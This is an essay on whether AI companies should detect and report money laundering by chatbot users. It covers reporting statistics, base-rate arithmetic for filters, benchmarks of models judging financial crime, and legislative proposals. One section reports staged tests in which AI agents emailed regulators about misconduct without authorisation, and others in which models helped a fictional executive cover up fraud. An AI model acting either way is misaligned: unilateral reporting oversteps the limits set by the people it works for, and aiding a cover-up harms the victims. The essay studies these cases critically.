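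Investigators use reports from banks and other businesses more to build cases than to start them. About one in ten cases that American tax investigators opened in 2025 began with a suspicious activity report, but in 89 per cent the main suspect already appeared in a report of some kind, including routine reports of large cash payments. At the FBI, 27 per cent of active public corruption investigations were linked to a suspicious activity or cash report.

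A link doesn't show that the report helped. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the reports have become less valuable four years in a row. In FinCEN's survey, 91 per cent of the investigators and other users who replied found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the survey less useful. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reports that the Government Accountability Office found American agencies mostly don't record how they use the reports, so better evidence is scarce.

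The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* estimates that the reports helped to take or withhold £230.4 million from suspects in the year ending 2023, 36 per cent of the total taken or withheld that year. That is a respectable share, but a report that "helped" could have supplied anything from a decisive tip to a minor detail.

### What AI companies do now

AI companies use automatic classifiers to scan conversations for signs that a user is breaking their rules, and staff review some of the flagged conversations. The company can then block an answer, warn the user or close the account. Anthropic has said that it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

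In August 2025, OpenAI described when it would report a user to the police. A small team reviews conversations in which somebody seems to be planning to harm others, and may refer a case if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. This test looked too strict after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the suspect's account in June 2025 and considered telling the police, but decided the case didn't meet its threshold. It has since loosened its criteria.

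If a minister's nephew asks an AI assistant for a false story to give a bank, a company that reports users only over threats of physical harm might close his account, but it wouldn't tell anyone about his uncle.

An AI company could report him anyway. The National Crime Agency says that any organisation or individual in Britain can file a suspicious activity report, and that doing so may protect the filer from a laundering charge, which could matter to an AI company whose staff have read a confession. FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited*, written for firms that transfer money, explains that American law protects financial businesses from being sued over their reports. An AI company that volunteered a customer's conversations couldn't count on the same protection.

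### Ninety-five launderers and 9,999 other people

The main difficulty with detection is arithmetic. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose users have 1,000,000 conversations about company structures, of which 100 are illicit. A filter catches 95 per cent of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The share of its alerts that are right is

(100 × 0.95) ÷ (100 × 0.95 + 999,900 × 0.01) = 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

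The filter produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones because innocent conversations far outnumber those involving laundering. For half its alerts to be correct without missing more launderers, it would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 innocent conversations.

Reviewing these alerts wouldn't be expensive. At ten minutes each, they would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. But the reviewer would mostly be reading the same text that the filter misclassified. She would need information from outside the conversation to do better than the filter.

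Suppose that, among the users the filter flagged, account history contains something suspicious for 60 per cent of the launderers and 2 per cent of the innocent users. Suppose also that payment data then adds a warning sign for half of the remaining launderers and 5 per cent of the remaining innocent users.

| Evidence required | True alerts | False alerts | Share right | Launderers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
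| Conversation | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5 |
| Conversation and account history | 57 | 200 | 22% | 43 |
| Conversation, history and payments | 29 | 10 | 74% | 71 |

Each extra requirement makes an alert more trustworthy but lets more launderers through. An investigator would probably prefer the list of alerts that meet every requirement, though a legislator who had promised to stop laundering might be less satisfied with it.

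The middle row also assumes that innocent people who trigger a laundering filter have account histories like those of typical users, which may be badly wrong. Many will be lawyers, journalists and compliance officers who ask about hidden ownership every week, so their histories will look suspicious too. If 20 per cent of the innocent people who trigger the filter have such a history, false alerts rise from 200 to 2,000 and the share of alerts that are correct falls from 22 per cent to under 3.

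Payment data would help more, but AI companies rarely have the useful kind, because they can't learn about a road contract from a subscription fee. They learn more when their agents pay invoices or form companies for customers. If 500 in every million companies formed by agents were for launderers, 4.5 per cent of the same filter's flags would be correct, about five times the share for ordinary conversations.

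The US Treasury is also considering whether to let banks factor in how long they have known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). An AI company can see how old an account is, but a corrupt official may have used his for speeches and holiday plans for two years before he asks about trusts.

### How well do models judge financial crime?

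Judging suspicious cases more accurately could ease this problem, and AI companies might use their own models to do it. In tests so far, models have assessed bank records or written scenarios rather than chatbot conversations, but the task is similar because they must decide whether a suspicious-looking case deserves a closer look.

The most demanding is L1 AML Bench, which Bretton AI released in December 2026. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall 2026) reports the results for 14 models on 79 investigations of the kind that a bank's junior analysts do. To pass, a model had both to decide correctly whether to escalate the case and to write an accurate record that the bank could defend. Google's two Gemini 4 models did best. Argon passed 43 per cent of the investigations and Carbon passed 40 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 per cent, and OpenAI's two models, GPT-6 Astra and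 GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 34 and 33 per cent. The difference between 43 and 33 per cent is about eight cases, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

The models reached the same decision as human analysts 65 per cent of the time, which means that much of the failure was in the paperwork. An AI company choosing which conversations to review might care less about paperwork than a bank would, but complicated cases should worry it more. The average pass rate was 13 per cent on cases with ten or more counterparties, and a kleptocrat's affairs usually involve many parties. Eight of the models more often missed cases that needed escalating than flagged harmless ones. For most models, the wrong decisions came mainly from poor judgement rather than misreading the data.

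Bretton sells AI services to banks, so it gains if general-purpose models look inadequate. The scores also treat the human analysts as correct. It is hard to say how bad 65 per cent is without knowing how often two analysts agree.

Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, found a similar error rate in May 2026. It tested whether models from four leading providers could spot possible financial crime and recommend the right next step in 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. Even the best model got about one in three risk ratings wrong, according to O’Donoghue’s *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*.

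Models do better on narrower questions. In his sanctions experiment, Huyut made up 12,200 bank customers, 1,200 of them listed people whose names he had often respelled, rearranged or mistyped. He gave the three open-weight models a written bank policy to apply, and they wrongly cleared only about 2 per cent of the listed people they checked. The model that was best at clearing innocent customers referred only 7 of 1,653 to an investigator, compared with 298 for the date-of-birth rule.

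Huyut's results also show how easily such a system can fail unnoticed. The name search that selected cases for the models missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, several times as many as any model missed. It found only 69 per cent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. One model's reasoning often correctly identified that the name and date matched, but the model still cleared the customer. Huyut's planned safety test wrongly suggested that the models were about as safe as the rule, until he found that 21 of his test customers had faulty birth dates.

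He recommends that people review a sample of the cases a model dismisses, as well as those it escalates. AI companies could do the same with conversations their filters pass, but staff would then read the chats of people nobody suspects.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes another safeguard for bank alerts. The model must cite evidence for each claim and list any evidence that is missing or contradicts its conclusion. The system then changes a small fact in the case and checks whether the recommendation and explanation change sensibly together. This could catch a model whose reasons don't match its decision, but it can't supply facts the company never had.

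AI may help investigators more than it helps the companies that run chatbots. *AMLBench* (2026) tests AI agents on tracing stolen cryptocurrency in real cases. The agent starts with a few clues and a period to search, chooses which transfers to look up, and uses each result to decide where to look next. It can follow the money from one wallet to another, whereas a chatbot company has only what the user says about where the money is.

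### When the model itself raises the alarm

An AI agent working inside a law firm or family office may see emails and contracts that banks never see, and in principle it could report what it finds. Experiments suggest that some models will do this without being asked.

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4, working as an agent at a fictional drug company, found evidence of falsified clinical trial results and emailed the Food and Drug Administration. The agent could send email freely, and its instructions told it to act boldly on its values. Anthropic said ordinary users were unlikely to see this behaviour and advised against giving models such instructions in ethically doubtful settings.

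Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues studied when agents report misconduct more closely in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), using a range of staged cases. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported more often when their instructions encouraged moral behaviour, and less often when they had a complicated task or a detailed workflow to follow. An agent doing routine paperwork for a corrupt client would have both a task and a workflow, so it might be less likely to report him than the drug company test suggests. Some models will instead help with a cover-up, as several did when a fictional chief executive told them to suppress evidence of fraud and violence.

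Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts that a model might one day be justified in reporting serious misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. For now, Askell and colleagues want Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting, because they think Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

The test results support their view of models' judgement. An agent also sees only the files it is given, so a payment that looks like a bribe may have an explanation in a file it can't open. Someone could also plant false documents to get a business rival into trouble. The choice of recipient matters too, because the police in a kleptocracy may work for the suspect. An agent that emailed them about a suspicious transfer abroad might be informing on an opposition politician trying to protect her savings.

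The case for letting AI agents report suspicious use is that people in the same position often stay silent, and an agent wouldn't risk losing a job by reporting. PwC's accountants in Malta, for example, asked about a mysterious company in the dos Santos affair and then seem to have dropped the matter.

Reporting to a person inside the firm avoids some of the danger. British firms under the anti-money-laundering rules generally already have an officer who receives staff suspicions and decides whether to tell the authorities. An agent could send its concerns to that officer, who could check the missing folder. This would help an honest firm that has a dishonest client, but not a firm whose own partners are the enablers, unless a record of the warning later made it harder for them to deny knowing.

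### Reporting users and reporting models

Proposals for AI companies to report dangerous users gained support after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called for a national rule on when AI companies must tell the police. Florida's plan to prosecute companies whose chatbots take part in crimes could have a similar effect to a reporting duty, since a company that had told the police about a user would be better able to defend itself. Both responses were designed to address violence rather than laundering.

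Other bills use similar language but cover problems with the models themselves. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House on 25 June 2026, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about a model's dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) adds that the department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders. The bill might require a report if tests showed that a new model could run a laundering network by itself, but not if a minister's nephew used a model to hide assets, because the danger comes from the user and the model is working as intended.

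American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house when they learn of it, though they don't have to look for it. A duty to report apparent money laundering could likewise apply only when an employee actually knows of it. But laundering is harder to recognize than an abusive image, which is itself illegal and which software can match against known copies. Asking about trusts is legal, and the meaning of the question depends on facts outside the conversation. A duty based on knowledge would give companies another reason not to look for laundering.

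### Too many reports or too few

A legal duty to report would probably produce far too many reports. Suppose, again with invented figures, that filing a report costs $50 and a company pays a $1 million fine for every launderer it fails to report. If the authorities catch every omission, filing makes financial sense whenever the chance that a conversation is illicit exceeds one in 20,000. In the earlier example the chance was one in 10,000 before the filter ran, so the company would save money by reporting everyone who asked about company structures.

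Real penalties are less certain than that, but banks face the same temptation to over-report. In October 2025 FinCEN and the US banking regulators issued guidance meant to cut unnecessary filings, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. A large AI company could quickly undo that work. If it had 50 million conversations about company structures a year and reported every alert from the filter in the example, fewer than 5,000 of its reports would be correct, but it would file about 505,000, more than half of Britain's current annual total.

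The people in the other 500,000 would never find out that they had been reported, because the ban on warning suspects also covers innocent people. In the United States, 464 agencies can search FinCEN's database directly, and authorised users ran almost 64 million searches in 2025. A false report about a bank customer shows them some of his payments. A false report from an AI company could include a journalist's notes on a source or a wife's plans to leave her husband. People who know this may stop asking AI assistants for help, including those with the best reasons to ask.

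Reporting nothing would also do harm, because British company agents file so few reports that even 95 good ones from an AI company would be a substantial addition. The most useful would be about people like the minister's nephew, who told a chatbot who had paid his uncle and what for. A bank might take years to work that out from transactions. But careful launderers don't reveal such details, so the reports would mostly expose careless ones, and more people would become careful if the duty to report were widely known.

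A narrow, voluntary system would produce many of these leads and burden everyone else much less. A company would file a report only after a trained employee had read the conversation and found a specific plan to deceive a bank, a registry or a court. The law would protect the company from lawsuits over reports made in good faith and wouldn't punish it for an honest failure to spot a launderer. The weakness is that a company could choose to report nobody, as many company formation agents seem to do now.

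If a flagged conversation falls short of this standard, the company could keep it for a fixed time and hand it over only under a court order. Tax investigators mostly use bank reports to investigate suspects they have already identified, and they could use saved conversations the same way. Prosecutors in Florida read Phoenix Ikner's ChatGPT conversations after the shooting he is accused of, though OpenAI had not reported them beforehand. An investigator who already suspects a minister could similarly ask a judge for the nephew's conversations, and the software founder's questions about holding companies would stay out of a police database.
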